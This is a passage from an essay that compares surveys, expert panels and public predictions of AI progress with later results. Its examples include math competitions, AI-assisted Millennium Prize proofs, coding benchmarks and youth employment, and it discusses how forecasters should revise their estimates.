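The first three achievement dates are approximate, because nobody ran an official test. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex model wrote short Python functions from descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4 earned the top grade on the American advanced-placement history exam, and by then it could also translate the major languages well. The Putnam date is firmer, because in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student scored 90 on the same paper.

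AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were fairly accurate about the tasks they expected machines to master soon. Their forecasts were about three years too late for writing Python code and essays, and about a year too late for translation. Their forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition was about 25 years too late, since they expected machines to take 34 years to succeed at it and it took about nine.

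Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer waves and three had earlier ones. Those three were the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and a bestselling novel, which had been the three most distant tasks in 2016. Respondents seem to have become more pessimistic about easy tasks and more optimistic about hard ones.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. Because the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, they can't show that a task has already been done. In 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would win the World Series of Poker by 2020, but the 2023 survey could only produce a later date, whatever had happened in between. The 2023 survey took place almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, yet it gave a later date for the history essay than the 2016 survey had. The revisions are therefore weak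 evidence that respondents had lost confidence in the easier tasks.

### The Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. ESPAI's 2023 respondents expected HLMI to arrive before a machine that could take a list of such problems and solve one "without more input from humans".

OpenAI did almost exactly this less than three years later. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours in total. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a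 language in which a computer can check every step. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI said its agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. This possibility matters more for who deserves credit than for the forecast, since every such model learns from human mathematics and ESPAI's condition concerned help with the task itself.

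The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is more famous but matches the survey question less well. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

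The respondents' error is slightly larger than it appears from the dates, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible up to a year before a laboratory has built a system to do it.

### Panels and newsletters

LEAP asked a similar question in August and September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. It asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median answers of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% among experts.

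These forecasts could still prove right on a technicality. The question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it does only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its one previous acceptance, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication. A similar delay would take the Navier–Stokes proof past the 2030 deadline. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution probably could not have been produced without it. The Riemann proof might not meet this condition, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

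Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, knew these rules and still gave 40% for 2030. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which would be mid-2026. A rival company solved one that September. Mayland suspected that other panellists had not seen the remark or had given the rules more weight. If the answer turns out to be yes, a forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.64 (0.8²) and Mayland's has 0.36 (0.6²).

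Other forecasters were surprised too. In June 2026 the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median date of December 2035, although they were forecasting publication in a peer-reviewed journal. After the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, as Williams reports. The Riemann proof came weeks before that deadline. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this forecast alone is weak evidence of error, but it fits the pattern of the others.

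The clearest case of AI progress outpacing a forecast is in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, that asked panellists to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

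That miss looks worse than it was, because the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 14% is about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added two problems to the ones AI could solve. Still, the institute had already shown in a September 2025 paper that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

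People who follow AI closely have done better on tests of this kind. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Measure | When they answered | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
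| Machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

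Respondents' forecasts were almost exact for two of the five tests, too high for one and too low for two. Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Revenue grew nearly fivefold from about $6.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Todd's review of October 2026 compares 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd also reports that models scored about three times what he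 himself had predicted on one test of hard mathematics.

Over this period, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters. Company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to discount what they say, but they also see systems before release. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems was probably based on work in progress.

### Forecasts that came due too early

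The record looks very different for predictions that AI would replace people or surpass them at everything. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true.

The oldest of the four failed forecasts is by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

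A score of one in five exaggerates how badly such people forecast. The Ledger's editors pick the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and they count a near miss as a failure. Amodei's forecast might come true a year or two late, while Simon's is already more than forty years late. Hinton's error shows that a machine could become very good at reading scans without replacing radiologists, because reading scans is only part of their job. Altman's prediction depended on what employers did as well as on the technology.

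Employment figures for 2026 show effects that are small or whose cause economists dispute. The best evidence of harm concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) similarly reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no clear fall in the total number of employees.

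Neither result proves that AI is the cause. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that in Canada the hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If a weak economy leads employers to cut junior posts everywhere, exposed jobs could decline for reasons that have little to do with AI. People with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2023 but about 7% by late 2025. Some of LEAP's panellists attributed the low level to AI and others to the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040.

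Call centres are a useful test because in 2016 ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could match human telephone banking staff by 2024. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts employment in the industry 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline follows ten years of growth, but it is far from a takeover. Either AI still can't handle the difficult calls or companies have been slow to use it, and the employment figures don't show which.

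For the same reason, these figures can't be used to score forecasts of HLMI or FAOL, which concern only what machines could do. They count against forecasts of large job losses by 2026. They also fit the view of most economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who expect employment to change slowly even if AI improves fast, but those forecasts are for 2030 and 2050 and can't be properly tested yet.

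### What a miss in 2026 implies about 2100

Readers can already test the beliefs behind a forecast for 2116, such as which tasks are hard, though its result will come too late for anyone alive in 2026 to act on. ESPAI's respondents expected the Millennium problem to be solved after HLMI, which makes sense if a machine must match people at everything before it can surpass the best mathematicians. But OpenAI's system solved the problem while machines still couldn't do most physical work, so that assumption was false.

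This finding undermines the optimistic argument that the proofs show HLMI must be close, as well as the pessimistic one, because both rely on the same link between mathematics and general ability. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Full automation arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. Suppose only three tasks remained, and forecasters expected machines to master mathematics in 27 years, surgery in 30 and the care of toddlers in 50. They would expect full automation in 50 years. If machines mastered mathematics after three years instead, that date would stay the same unless the same methods also sped up progress on the other two tasks. A surprise in one field should change the forecast for full automation only to the extent that progress in the fields has a common cause.

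The 2016 respondents' forecasts were too late for some kinds of work and too early for others, so no single factor can correct a forecast that covers all of them. They overestimated the wait for the Putnam competition and for publishable theorems by a factor of about four. Dividing the 93-year wait for FAOL by four would move it from 2116 to about 2046. But the same respondents expected laundry-folding robots within six years, and the robots had still not arrived after ten. Correcting by that task would move FAOL later.

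How much a surprise should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it was under one view than another. For example, someone might give equal odds to a fast world, with HLMI in the 2030s, and a slow one, with HLMI around 2100. She thinks AI had a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2026 in the fast world and a 4% chance in the slow one. After the proof, her probability for the fast world rises from 50% to 83% (0.20 ÷ 0.24). If she had instead given the slow world a 15% chance, because mathematics might be easy for machines in either world when a computer can check the answers, her probability for the fast world would rise only to 57% (0.20 ÷ 0.35).

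In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. A year of results on five tests was not enough to show which group's view of the future was right. Epoch AI also notes that some people expect HLMI later because they think such tests are a poor guide to real work, not because they expect low scores.

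A series of revisions can reveal an error before any forecast comes due. If a forecaster gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 but expects to say 60% next year, she should say 60% now. A good forecaster can't know which way the next piece of evidence will move her forecast, so over time her revisions should go in both directions. When they keep going the same way, she is probably reacting too little to each piece of news, and an observer could improve on her forecast by moving it further in that direction.

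A forecaster's median year can move later simply because time passes. Someone who always gives HLMI a 3% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about 23 years away, so each year without HLMI moves that median one year later. Small, steady moves towards later dates can therefore be sensible, but steady moves towards earlier dates are harder to justify. Moravec's date moved more than four decades later in about two decades, which is too much for the passage of time to explain, although he also changed the budget.

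Several forecasts have moved earlier, including Cotra's and the Metaculus median for general AI. But two or three moves in the same direction could be chance. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time. The forecasters also responded to the same events, so their revisions are not independent. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and it has since moved them earlier again. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the date for high-level machine intelligence has only moved earlier, but the date for full automation of labor has moved both ways, which suggests an unstable answer more than a consistent bias.

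The evidence of a consistent error is stronger for LEAP's forecasts of test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its panel's forecasts were too low on three tests in 2025, on LiveCodeBench Pro that winter, and on software tasks the following spring. Panellists who know this record have good reason to raise their next forecast of a test score before seeing any new result. They have much less reason to change a forecast about nursing or plumbing, where forecasts so far have more often overestimated progress.
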